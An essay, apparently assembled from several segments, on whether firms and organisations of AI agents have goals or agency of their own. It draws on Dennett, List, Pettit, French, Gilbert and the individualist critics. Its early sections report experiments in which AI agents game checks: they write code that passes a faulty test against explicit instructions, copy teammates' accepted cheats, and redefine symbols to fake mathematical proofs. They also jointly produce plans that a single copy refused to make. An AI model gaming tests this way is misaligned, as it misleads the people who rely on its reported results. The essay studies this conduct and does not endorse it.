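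The organisations also showed some of the persistence that a goal requires. When an AI agent refused to contribute, the others worked around it and still produced the plan the client wanted. They did much the same for clients in several industries. The groups in the mouse experiment, by contrast, never had to overcome an obstacle to killing the mice.

If the consultancies had a goal, it was probably to give clients what they asked for rather than to harm borrowers or patients. Even when Shen and colleagues told the AI agents to ignore ethics, in two of the ten tasks, on hospital costs and interest-free credit, the organisations wrote some proposals that scored well for both business and ethics. A stricter test would change the facts of one request. If lending to poor families lost the bank money, an organisation that wanted to satisfy the bank should stop recommending such loans.

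It is less clear that this goal differed from the members' goals. The AI agents got their aims from the client's request and the prompts that set out each role, and an agent that projected the bank's income was doing its job, just as Simon's secretary does when typing letters. The experiment shows that copies of a model, each given part of a task, can jointly pursue something that the same model would refuse to pursue if given the whole task. A person in such a job would also have personal goals that one could compare with the firm's. An AI agent whose work begins and ends with a prompt has no wage or life outside the job, so one has to infer what it wants from what other copies do when they work alone.

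### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed only what AI agents could see of one another's work. The agents all had the same job, unlike those in the consultancies. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model. Each had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty and would fail any correct program. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and told the agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

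Only 7 per cent of the AI agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The teams' instructions included an extra sentence saying that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The first-round cheating therefore came from this statement about how the system judged work, not from having colleagues.

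When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94 per cent of the AI agents cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid's main explanation is that the agents took acceptance as permission to cheat. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Most of them still cheated, so permission can't be the whole explanation. They could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest program failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 AI agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Review therefore looks even weaker as a remedy, at least if others can still copy rejected work.

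Warnings worked better, but only when they came early. When an honest AI agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20 per cent cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted the cheat before the same warning was posted.

Vaid also connected AI agents in networks of 256, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted member of each network cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The record in these networks did not label any work as accepted, so cheating can spread by example alone.

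Someone had planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but cheating can also start without help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents at Google DeepMind that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures with a computerised proof checker. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make the statement trivially true. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Vaid notes that some agents in a similar research swarm reported a cheat to the others but had no way to stop it from spreading.

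Members also differ in how they respond to bad examples. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. So a model that resists one kind of bad example may follow another.

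There is little sign that cheating became a goal of the teams. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 AI agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, Vaid gave AI agents a second problem and a blank record. Of those whose first record had shown a cheat that the system accepted, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, while the figure was 32 per cent for those whose first record had been empty. But when a new copy took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The effect came mostly from the agent's own earlier conversation, and largely disappeared when another agent replaced it.

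## From divergent goals to agency: the argument and its premises

If a firm pursues something that none of its members wants, it is tempting to conclude that the firm itself must want it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The firm has an effective goal.
2. Its members do not have that goal.
3. The best explanation of the firm's conduct ascribes the goal to the firm itself.
4. If the best explanation of something's conduct is that it has goals and beliefs and acts on them, then it is an agent.
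5. So the firm is an agent.

Step 3 mentions only a goal, but step 4 also requires beliefs, so step 3 has to ascribe both to the firm. The conclusion then follows from steps 3 and 4 alone. What the members want matters only as evidence for step 3. If they all share the firm's goal, their wishes may be enough to explain its conduct, but if they don't, something else has to explain it.

Steps 1 and 2 are true of some firms at most. Step 1 fails for the groups in the mouse experiment, where the deaths were only a side effect of earning €10, and for a board that has approved a single unwanted plant. Step 2 fails wherever some members share the goal, as senior executives at Wells Fargo partly did. Alder, the imaginary mixer maker whose budget rule makes its managers pursue sales, satisfies both steps if we don't count what people pursue only as a means. Even for Alder, the argument depends on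 steps 3 and 4.

### The intentional stance

Step 4 comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. The intentional stance assumes that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow the current through its circuits, but can safely predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

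*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". People often take this stance towards firms. A newspaper might report that a supermarket cut the price of milk because it wanted its customers back and thought its rival couldn't afford to follow. Economists do the same when they model a firm as a rational maximiser of profit.

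For Dennett, being an intentional system is just being predictable in this way. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, and instead treats successful explanation as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. Step 4 of the argument about firms is therefore true by definition on Dennett's view, but on List's it is an inference that can go wrong, just as someone with a licence may have forgotten how to drive.

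### Thermostats

The standard objection to step 4 is that it implies that very simple devices are agents. If we say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17, we correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. If that is enough for agency, we say very little about a firm when we call it an agent.

Dennett accepted much of this but replied that the difference is a matter of degree. The same thermostat could control a room or a tank of water, so nothing about it makes its "belief" a belief about rooms. If engineers gave it more sensors and more ways to respond, fewer and fewer descriptions would fit, until it was hard to describe the device without mentioning the house and its temperature. The word "voluminously" in Dennett's definition also helps distinguish a thermostat from more complex systems, since a thermostat has very little behavior to predict.

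List is stricter, and would call something a choice-making agent only if doing so explains its conduct clearly better than the alternatives do. This is often true of human beings, but not of thermostats or chess computers. A chess computer's program determines its move in every position, so one can describe it as following a rule that leads from each position to the next, without mentioning goals. List adds that if the rule can only be stated as "make the move that scores highest", the description may still include a goal.

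This reply deals with thermostats, but firms raise a further difficulty. We can replace "the thermostat wants the room warmer" with a description of a metal strip and a switch, but replacing "the supermarket wants its customers back" means describing managers, who have beliefs and desires themselves. Everyone agrees that understanding why the price of milk fell requires the intentional stance, but they disagree about whether to take it towards the supermarket or towards the people who run it. The fact that physics can't predict a supermarket's prices is therefore no evidence that the supermarket is an agent in addition to its managers.

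### The conditions for agency

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* sets a more demanding standard for agency than predictability. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that the book starts from the usual philosophical conditions, that an agent has beliefs, desires and a capacity to act on them.

Their simplest example is a robot that stands bottles upright on a table. It scans the table for fallen bottles, moves to each one and adjusts its grip to the bottle's size and position. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, contrasts this robot with a sunflower. The sunflower also reliably brings about an outcome, since it keeps facing the sun, but it copes with only one kind of change. An agent has to pursue its goal in more varied circumstances, so it needs some way of registering what they are.

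List and Pettit also expect an agent to be at least modestly rational. They have three kinds of standard, which a firm might meet as follows:

- **Attitude to fact:** When customers return twice as many mixers as usual, the company notices and lowers its estimate of the mixers' quality.
- **Attitude to attitude:** The company does not plan on the basis that it can afford a new plant and also on the basis that it can't.
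- **Attitude to action:** If the company has decided to build the plant and believes that it needs planning permission, it applies for permission.

No agent meets these standards all the time. The robot may misjudge a bottle in poor light or knock one to the floor. But a board that lets each majority vote stand, even when the results contradict each other, has no stable view to act on. When the discursive dilemma leaves a board in this position, its answers differ from each director's, but this divergence comes from inconsistency, so it counts against the board's being an agent.

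### One effect, one act or one agent

Many people can produce a single effect without acting together. In a fish market, for example, buyers might want 120 − 10P crates at a price of £P, while sellers offer 10P − 20. At £7, both quantities are 50. If a storm then reduces the catch, so that sellers offer only 10P − 40, the price rises to £8 and both quantities are 40. The price keeps moving to where supply equals demand, although buyers would like it lower, sellers would like it higher, and nobody is trying to balance the two quantities.

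None of the traders aims for balance, yet the market still reaches it when circumstances change. It would be odd to infer that the market wants balance, because the traders' own goals explain every step. A seller with unsold fish cuts the price, and a buyer who finds an empty stall offers more. The market as a whole doesn't register the size of the catch or compare ways of responding to it. A group can therefore diverge completely from its members' goals without being an agent.

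People can also perform one act together without becoming one agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. They share a goal and a plan. But there may be no fact about what this group would do if the same people were out hiking and found a child on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would think of. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, which Pettit calls a plan for making plans, and these procedures remain when its staff change.

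Pettit requires members to go along with these procedures, but they need not do so gladly. A worker may take a job because the alternative is starvation, and may dislike everything the company does. The worker only has to play a part knowingly and accept that others will play theirs. Pettit thinks this distinguishes companies from ant colonies, whose members contribute more or less automatically. It would also rule out a group agent made up of contractors who each make one part of a weapon without knowing what the parts are for, however well the weapon worked.

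A group agent in this sense can have goals that none of its members share, since members need only acquiesce in what the group does. Its goals don't have to diverge from theirs, because members may also be enthusiastic about what it does.

### Whose goal explains the conduct?

Step 3 is the claim that the firm's own goal best explains its conduct. One might check this against Alder's behaviour. Its managers always take the course that sells more mixers, but this could mean either that the company is pursuing total sales or that each regional manager is pursuing sales in their own region and the total rises as a result.

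A case where a manager's goal conflicts with increasing Alder's total sales would help to decide whether Alder itself wants sales. Suppose that Alder's northern region has £100,000 to spend. Discounts would attract 5,000 buyers from the southern region, while advertising would attract 2,000 people who would otherwise not have bought an Alder mixer. The discounts would do more for the northern manager's budget but would not increase Alder's total sales. If the money goes on discounts, "Alder wants sales" is only a loose summary of what several managers want, much like "the market wants balance". If head office moves the money to advertising, and does so whenever regions take each other's customers, something in Alder compares results for the whole company and acts on the comparison.

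That something may just be a planner at head office, in which case one could ascribe the goal to the planner. List's account of causation suggests how to choose between the two explanations. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. When a committee member votes by raising an arm, the intention to vote yes makes the difference. The exact pattern of brain activity does not, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm.

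Suppose that Alder's planner falls ill and a deputy with quite different ambitions takes over. If the deputy reads the same sales reports, applies the same target and also moves the money to advertising, then the target and the reports explain the decision, and the planner's personality made no difference. If the deputy instead leaves the money where it was, the planner's own judgement explains the original decision, and ascribing it to Alder adds nothing. So step 3 may be true of some companies but not others, or of a company's routine purchases but not of a merger that its chief executive insisted on.

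Wells Fargo provides some evidence of this kind. The bank dismissed thousands of employees while their colleagues continued to open unauthorised accounts. The sales targets evidently mattered more than which employees worked in a branch. This supports an explanation at the level of the bank, although an individualist will reply that targets work only through people who read them and worry about their jobs. It is weaker evidence that the bank had beliefs and a goal of its own, because a prison's walls also affect what people do, whoever the prisoners are, and nobody ascribes goals to the walls.

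### Decision structures and joint commitments

Two other philosophers identify group agents by how members are organised or bound together, rather than by whether the group is predictable. The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that this structure consists of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. The chart determines who takes part in a decision and at what level, and the rules determine when the result counts as the corporation's. Together they turn what various people do and intend into a single corporate decision.

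Suppose three managers at a chemical company approve the purchase of a rival. One expects a promotion, one is tired of arguing and one believes in the deal. If they have followed the company's procedures and the purchase implements its policy of expansion, French would say that the company bought the rival to expand, whatever the managers' private reasons. But if one of them signs the contract secretly, in breach of the rules, the company has not made the decision, even if the purchase helps it expand.

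If a board follows its rules and builds a plant that no director wants, the company clearly intends to build it by French's criterion. The criterion fits Alder much less well, because no board decision or policy ever made sales the company's goal. The same is true of growth at the imaginary business school whose dean promised posts to every department. Effective goals often arise without anyone deciding on them, so a theory based on official decisions will leave them out. French's account therefore supports the claim that firms are agents, but it gives little support to an argument that starts from unofficial goals.

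Pettit's account has a similar difficulty. Pettit thinks that a group needs a voice that its members agree to follow, which may come from a single spokesperson or a procedure. The voice gives the group a belief or an intention by ascribing it, rather than reporting one the group already had. A person who fails to do what they said they intended can claim to have misread their own mind, but Pettit argues that a company that announces a five-year guarantee can't claim that its spokesperson misread its intentions, because there was nothing to misread. If a group gains enough from being reliable, it can also pledge to act, which rules out the excuse that it changed its mind.

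Judged only by its official voice, which promises to serve customers, Alder would have that goal and constantly fail to act on it. But Pettit allows that a group has attitudes beyond those it announces, and that observers can infer some of them from its behaviour. One could therefore call Alder a hypocrite, or compare it to a person who sincerely values health but smokes. Such people are still agents, so a gap between official and effective goals doesn't rule out agency in a company either. But if the gap is wide enough, it becomes unclear which set of attitudes is the company's own.

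The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from the ties between people. In Gilbert's best-known example, two people are out for a walk together. If one strides off without a word, the other has a right to complain, which a stranger who happened to be walking alongside would not have. Gilbert's explanation is that the two walkers have a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. People who are jointly committed to doing or believing something "as a body" form what Gilbert calls a plural subject, which Fourie describes as distinct from the individuals who enter the commitment.

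A group can be jointly committed to a view or goal that none of its members shares. A committee can be committed to the view that a candidate is excellent although each member privately has doubts, and a member who voices those doubts publicly will have to explain why. The five directors who all voted for an expansion that none of them wanted may be in the same position. But two people on a walk together already form a plural subject, although they may have no procedures for dealing with anything but the walk. By Pettit's standard, they are no more a group agent than the rescuers on the beach.

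The joint commitments Gilbert describes can be hard to find in a large company. A warehouse packer has a contract with the company but may never have agreed to anything with its shareholders, most of whom don't know that the warehouse exists. Joint commitment may describe a board or a small partnership well, but an account based on decision structures or acquiescence seems more realistic for a company with ten thousand employees.

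### Where divergence and agency part

The table applies Pettit's conditions, and List and Pettit's standards of rationality, to earlier cases as well as to the fish market and a workshop whose owner makes all the decisions.

| Case | Does its conduct diverge from its members' goals? | Where are the goals and beliefs that guide it? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish market | Yes, nobody aims to balance supply and demand | In each trader separately | No |
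| Workshop with a sole owner | Not from the owner's | In the owner | The owner is, but there is little reason to add the workshop |
| One of two rival firms whose managers maximise a mixture of profit and sales | Yes, nobody wants the mixture for its own sake | The goal is in the contract and the beliefs are the manager's | Doubtful, since two people explain all it does |
| Clean company that a bidder buys and turns dirty | Not after the sale, since the bidder wants the extra profit | Partly in the new owner, and partly in departments and procedures that remain | Perhaps, but the end of divergence doesn't decide it |
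| Board that votes on three conditions and builds a plant no director wants | Yes | In the board's answers, which its rule keeps consistent | Yes, if it regularly decides this way and the company acts on the results |

The workshop resembles a case Pettit discusses, in which everyone in a group follows one dictator. One could call this a group agent, or equally a single agent who has gained power by getting others to cooperate.

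Each firm in the third row has at least a stated objective and someone who adapts output to pursue it, but the two firms together have neither. Both owners earn less than they would if both rewarded only profit, so the result diverges from what everyone in the industry wants, but the industry, like the fish market, is not an agent.

The takeover case shows most clearly that the two questions are separate. While the company is clean, its conduct matches its shareholders' wishes. Its conduct diverges from those wishes if the board turns the company dirty to deter a bidder, and matches the new owner's wishes after a takeover. The same departments may keep the same records and carry out decisions in the same way throughout. If the company was an agent at the start, it remains one when its conduct diverges from the shareholders' wishes and when a new owner arrives.

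A group can also be an agent when its goals match those of its members. Suppose forty people who all want to restore a polluted river, for its own sake, form a cooperative. They elect a committee, keep records of the water quality, correct plans that contradict each other and revise them after a flood. The cooperative meets the conditions for group agency as well as any company does. Its agency might be harder to detect, because "the members want a clean river" and "the cooperative wants a clean river" lead to much the same predictions. If half the members left and the committee carried on with the same plans, the second description would start to give better predictions.

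Being an agent can still lead a group to diverge from its members. When the majority answers to connected questions are inconsistent, a group can become consistent only by adopting at least one answer that most members reject, unless some of them change their minds. Pettit concludes that the group's voice must then be relatively independent of its members' views on each issue. In such cases the group diverges because it maintains a consistent view, as an agent should. Inferring agency from divergence, as the five-step argument does, works less well because divergence has many other causes.

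### Firms and AI systems as artificial agents

Some writers treat firms and AI systems as two kinds of artificial agent. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, applies the definition from a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Under that definition, something is an agent if we can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, as a robot does with cameras and motors. A thermostat would also pass this test, so Kuipers's account of knowledge and inference matters more. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in the minds and skills of its people. It draws conclusions partly through fixed business processes and partly by having members check one person's decision against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on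 it.

Kuipers thinks that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, but that one can't effectively distinguish the agency of a tiny corporation from that of the people who created it. Kuipers's evidence is that Apple forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if the two had been the same agent. This shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was an agent, because a group of friends can also stop inviting the person who brought them together. Kuipers acknowledges that one could see the dismissal as a political struggle among senior managers, but replies that such a struggle may be how a corporation makes a decision, much as competition between nerve cells can settle which of them becomes active.

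Kuipers also describes how corporations differ from human beings. Corporations probably aren't conscious, so they can't feel guilt, and they depend on people like Jobs to imagine products that don't yet exist. They can also split, merge and own one another, which makes them hard to count. Kuipers thinks selection gives corporations a drive to survive, while a robot may or may not have one. But a firm's long life doesn't prove it has such a drive, since fixed habits can also keep it in business.

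List reaches a similar view by a different route, in a paper mainly about free will. List defines free will as intentional agency together with alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions, and argues that some AI systems could meet these conditions and that suitably organised companies arguably do. In List's terms, the AI systems have electronic hardware and the companies have social hardware. Either can count as an agent in this sense without being conscious, even though its parts follow rules. List also cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations respond to reasons through mechanisms of their own and are not puppets of outside forces.

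Some objections to calling language models agents also apply to firms. A language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs and only produces likely sequences of words. A company's sales and legal departments may also give a customer inconsistent answers. In replying to the objection about language models, List draws on Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate internal picture of the world could help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of places and dates inside such models. Researchers can look for a company's beliefs more directly, by reading its files and checking whether its departments rely on them.

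Firms might be better candidates for agency than language models on a theory that ties agency to the organisation of living things. According to Fourie, this theory requires a system to maintain its own boundaries, to have norms that come from what it needs to exist, and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current language models are not agents. A firm recruits its own members and has to pay its bills to survive, whereas a language model continues to exist even if it answers badly. But the law sets many of a firm's boundaries, and it is unclear how far conditions meant for organisms apply to a firm, which can merge with another by signing a contract.

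Step 3 is also harder to establish for firms than for single AI models. As far as anyone knows, an AI model's components have no beliefs and goals of their own, so if the intentional stance best explains the model's conduct, there is no smaller agent inside it that could explain that conduct instead. A firm's members are undoubtedly agents, so anyone who ascribes a goal to the firm must show that this explains something that the members' own goals, jobs and beliefs do not. The same applies to an organisation made of copies of an AI model, if each copy is an agent. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the consultancies proposed loans that a single copy had refused to recommend, but this change in conduct was not enough to show that a consultancy was an agent in addition to its copies. One would also need to know whether the consultancy kept track of its aims and corrected its own mistakes,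 or whether each copy did its part and nothing coordinated their work.

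## The case that only people have goals

Individualists can accept that firms produce results that none of their members wants, since markets do this every day. But they deny that a firm needs a goal of its own to do so.

### The firm as a bundle of contracts

Jensen and Meckling complained that economists treated the firm as a "black box" that maximised profit, without explaining how people with conflicting objectives produced that result. In their view, a firm is a legal fiction, an artificial construct that the law treats as an individual, and it serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among workers, managers, lenders, suppliers, customers and shareholders. Each of these people pursues their own ends, and the firm's "behaviour" is the equilibrium that results, like a price in a market. We rarely think of the wheat market as a person with intentions, and Jensen and Meckling think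 we should not see a firm that way either. They therefore find it misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility. They take the same view of universities, hospitals, cities and the American federal government.

They also see little point in distinguishing what is inside a firm from what is outside it. Someone who buys a mixer may still have a right to a refund, so the customer's contract with the firm continues after the mixer leaves the factory. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had made a similar point about authority, arguing that telling an employee to type a letter rather than file a document is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna rather than bread. If the employee or the grocer lets you down, they said, you can stop dealing with them or sue, but you have no further power over them.

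One reply is that contracts with a company differ from a web of contracts among people. If 1,000 people each needed a contract with every other, they would need 499,500 contracts, and 999 would end whenever somebody left. If each has a contract with the company instead, they need only 1,000, and a departure ends one. The law makes this possible by letting a company own property and make contracts in its own name. An employee who resigns therefore leaves the desk, the files and the customers with the company, whereas a grocer who loses a customer keeps the shop. But this shows only that something lasting holds the contracts together. Nobody would say that a shell company with no staff wants anything, yet it can own property too.

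The comparison with a market fits some firms better than others. It fits Alder, the imaginary mixer maker, if regional managers take each other's customers and nobody intervenes, but not if head office compares results for the whole company and corrects them. Alder would consist of contracts in both cases, so a firm can be a nexus of contracts whether or not it behaves like a market.

### Do incentives leave anything to explain?

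Explanatory individualism is the view that a complete explanation of what a group does mentions only people and their beliefs, wishes, circumstances and dealings with one another. Van Bouwel describes three periods of lively debate about it, around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1957 the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins argued that full employment is only a halfway explanation of inflation, and that a "rock-bottom" explanation would derive the inflation from what individuals believe, want and own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* lists two claims under the opposing view, that social science cannot do without group-level explanations, and that some of these need no account of the individuals in the group.

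Individualists explain what a firm does by its members' goals. Wells Fargo's employees opened unauthorised accounts because they could earn bonuses for doing so and lose their jobs for missing their targets. Once we know this, we can predict that they will open more accounts when the targets rise and stop when the targets are removed. On this view, we can predict nothing more by adding that the bank itself wanted more accounts.

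List and Spiekermann (2013) try to reconcile the two sides in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. They accept that group-level facts supervene on facts about individuals, meaning two groups cannot differ without some difference in what their members think or do, or in how those members are connected. But they argue that group-level explanations are still needed when many different arrangements of individuals would have had the same effect.

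Suppose, for example, that a board of nine directors approves a plant by six votes to three, and builders arrive the next month. Of the 512 possible combinations of yes and no votes, 256 give a majority for the plant, and the builders would still have come if one of the six had voted no. An explanation that lists who voted which way therefore includes details that made no difference, while "the board approved the plant" states only the fact that did. But if the chair owns the land and would have blocked the plant if outvoted, the builders came because the chair was in favour, and the explanation has to mention the chair.

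An individualist can reply that "at least five directors voted yes" is still a statement about individuals, even though it doesn't name them. Similarly, "most employees feared for their jobs" explains Wells Fargo's accounts without listing thousands of employees or attributing a goal to the bank. List and Spiekermann's argument therefore shows that good explanations can ignore who the members are, but it doesn't yet show that a company wants something.

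Their argument supports the case for company goals more strongly when the arrangements have little in common except the outcome they serve. Suppose a hotel chain keeps its costs down by changing its laundry contractor one year, closing restaurants the next and replacing its booking software the year after. Different people think of each measure, one to win promotion, one to annoy a rival and one because the old software was maddening. Each measure has an individual explanation, but we can't use the three explanations together to predict what will happen when energy prises rise. Knowing that the chain keeps its costs down gives us some idea. The individualist will suspect that something at the individual level connects the three measures, such as a finance committee that approves only proposals that save money. That may well be true, but we would then have to ask whether the committee's members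 care about costs or whether any committee with the same instructions would have approved the same proposals.

### Useful pretence

Moen thinks that talk of group agents is often useful but never literally true. Moen relies on Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to something than we need to understand its behaviour. If we can understand a company by ascribing beliefs and desires only to its members, we shouldn't ascribe them to the company too.

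Moen borrows Pettit's distinction between three kinds of fiction. An expressive fiction is a figure of speech, as when someone says that a party believes in low taxes and means that its members do. A pragmatic fiction gives weight to someone who speaks for others. For example, Thomas Hobbes thought that a state has no voice except that of the person or assembly authorised to speak for it. A theoretical fiction is a simplification that helps with prediction. Scholars of international relations often build models in which a country "wants" to cut its defence spending if it "believes" that its neighbour will do the same, without supposing that countries have minds.

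Pettit rejects all three as accounts of well-organised groups. If a group's beliefs only summarised what most members believe, those beliefs would sometimes contradict one another, as in the discursive dilemma. Pettit thinks Hobbes missed this problem when he said that the majority's voice could count as everyone's. Pettit also denies that such groups are theoretical fictions. Following Dennett, he holds that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent is one, provided the interpretation predicts its behaviour well enough across many situations.

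Moen agrees that a group can't always adopt its majority's views, but replies that its members still control what it adopts instead, by choosing what to vote on and by voting strategically. This also undermines List and Pettit's frequent claim that we can't understand a company by looking only at individuals, just as we can't understand a person by looking only at neurons. Unlike a neuron, a director may well act to block a conclusion they dislike, for example by voting no on a question to stop a plant. Elsewhere Moen goes further and denies that treating groups as agents helps us predict what they will do.

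Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, also criticizes the comparison between how a mind depends on a brain and how a company's mind would depend on its members. We have reasons to believe in minds before we ask how they depend on brains. But whether a company has a mind is in dispute, so describing how it would depend on the members doesn't help to show that it exists. Spiegel adds that when a group's majorities conflict, we could simply conclude that the group has failed to form a view.

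Spiegel compares talk about groups to the laws of thermodynamics to explain why it is convenient. Saying that a gas expands when heated is much easier than following every molecule, but physicists can derive the behaviour of the gas from that of the molecules. Spiegel expects AI may one day help researchers describe groups in similar detail.

The comparison doesn't favour fictionalism as clearly as Spiegel suggests. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules without concluding that temperature is a fiction. Something that consists in other things is usually still real. So even if Moen is right that individual choices explain everything a company does, the company could still be an agent, provided that those choices together function as beliefs and goals. This is doubtful when a company's directors agree on a result in private and find reasons for it afterwards.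 It is more plausible when its departments rely on the same records and change their plans if the records show a mistake.

Spiegel also draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello to explain how people act together without forming a group agent. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys, they coordinate their movements, but each apparently wants the prey for itself. Human hunters can share the aim of catching an antelope, and each knows the others' roles as well as their own. In larger societies, shared conventions let strangers cooperate in the same way. Spiegel holds that at every stage there are only individuals who have synchronised their intentions, and that all members must at least want to belong to the group. This condition fits a hunting party better than a company, where many employees want only to be paid.

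### What we say when we say that a company acted

The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig starts from the grammar of sentences about groups. "Ann and Ben painted a house" can mean that each of them painted a house, or that they painted one together. On Ludwig's analysis, the difference lies in the number of events:

- **Separately:** for each of them, there is a painting of a house of which that person was the agent.
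- **Together:** there is one painting of a house of which each of them was an agent, and nobody else was.

Neither version mentions the pair as a third agent. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's work, Bratman explains Ludwig's further claim that if the two painted the house together intentionally, each had a suitable "we-intention". Roughly, each intended to do their part in something they would do together.

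"The company bought a field" is harder to analyse, because its subject is singular and most members had nothing to do with the purchase. Ludwig argues in *From plural to institutional agency* that we can still understand such action entirely in terms of individuals. On his account, the company is a system of status roles, which are positions that exist because people accept them and whose holders perform their functions by acting deliberately. A finance director's signature buys the field because the people concerned accept that whoever holds that position can sign for the company.

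This also explains how a company can have made mixers since 1920 even though nobody who worked there then is still alive. At each moment, the people who held the roles made the mixers. Ludwig's essay *Do corporations have minds of their own?* argues that individual agency is therefore enough to explain an institution's actions, even over a period in which every member is replaced.

Johannes Himmelreich proposed three sentences as counterexamples to the analysis, and Ludwig tries to answer them in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017). But even a perfect analysis would show only that we can truthfully say "the company bought a field" without believing in group agents. It would not show whether group agents exist, because that depends on how companies work, not on how we describe them.

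The analysis also fits actions better than goals. A purchase is an event, so one can ask who took part in it, but "Alder wants higher sales" doesn't describe a particular event, and no board accepted higher sales as the purpose of anyone's role. Ludwig could treat the sentence as shorthand for what people in those roles tend to do under the budget rule. That seems right for Alder, and it means the company has an effective goal but no mind.

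### Whether people are natural agents

All these individualists assume that each human being is one agent with one set of goals, but the American philosopher Carol Rovane disagrees. Normal development gives people experiences and control over a body but not, in Rovane's view, a single point of view from which to deliberate. They create one by weighing various considerations together and working out what would be best overall. A child who saves up for a bicycle has begun to do this, because today's spending has to fit next month's plan, while a younger child who acts on every impulse has not.

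On this view, an agent's boundaries needn't match a body's. Rovane gives the example of a student who lives in a traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public school. The student may deliberate from one point of view at home and another at school, and so be two agents. Several people can also form a single agent. When Columbia University's philosophy department reviewed the requirements for its doctorate, Rovane personally wanted to require only a dissertation. If the department had voted on each requirement separately, it might have ended up with a list that nobody could justify.

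Rovane recommends that members of a department instead pool everything relevant and reason from all of it, including considerations they would ignore if the decision were theirs alone. For instance, if they conclude that a language requirement is useless unless the standard is high, they have to ask whether the same is true of a logic requirement. Robert Oppenheimer similarly told the scientists who built the atomic bomb not to come to joint meetings with conclusions to defend. Rovane thinks people who reason this way lend part of their thinking to the group, so that the thoughts are literally the group's and not their own.

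If Rovane is right, individualists can't dismiss group agents as artificial, because individual agents are artificial in the same sense. Individualists can answer that hunger and pain give people goals before they deliberate about anything, and that companies have nothing similar. Rovane's argument concerns only agents that reflect on their reasons. It also sets a standard that few companies are likely to meet, and Rovane does not present it as a realistic model for very large groups. Boards that vote on each question and departments that bargain over posts don't reason together in the required way, and nobody at Alder has ever weighed higher sales against anything else.

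### Replacing the people

The two sides seem to make different predictions about what happens when people leave. If a company's goal is just that of certain people in it, the goal should change when people with other goals replace them, whereas a goal that belongs to the organisation should survive. This is hard to test because companies choose their new managers. A board that has already decided to cut costs may hire a manager known for cutting costs, and the cuts that follow will look like that manager's doing.

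In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers from one large American company to another. Their data, from 1969 to 1999, covered about 600 companies and just over 500 top managers, each of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. After adjusting for each company's usual conduct, general changes from year to year and circumstances such as company size, they tested whether a manager's companies differed in similar ways from what would be expected. For example, a manager might make more acquisitions than expected at one company and then do the same at the next.

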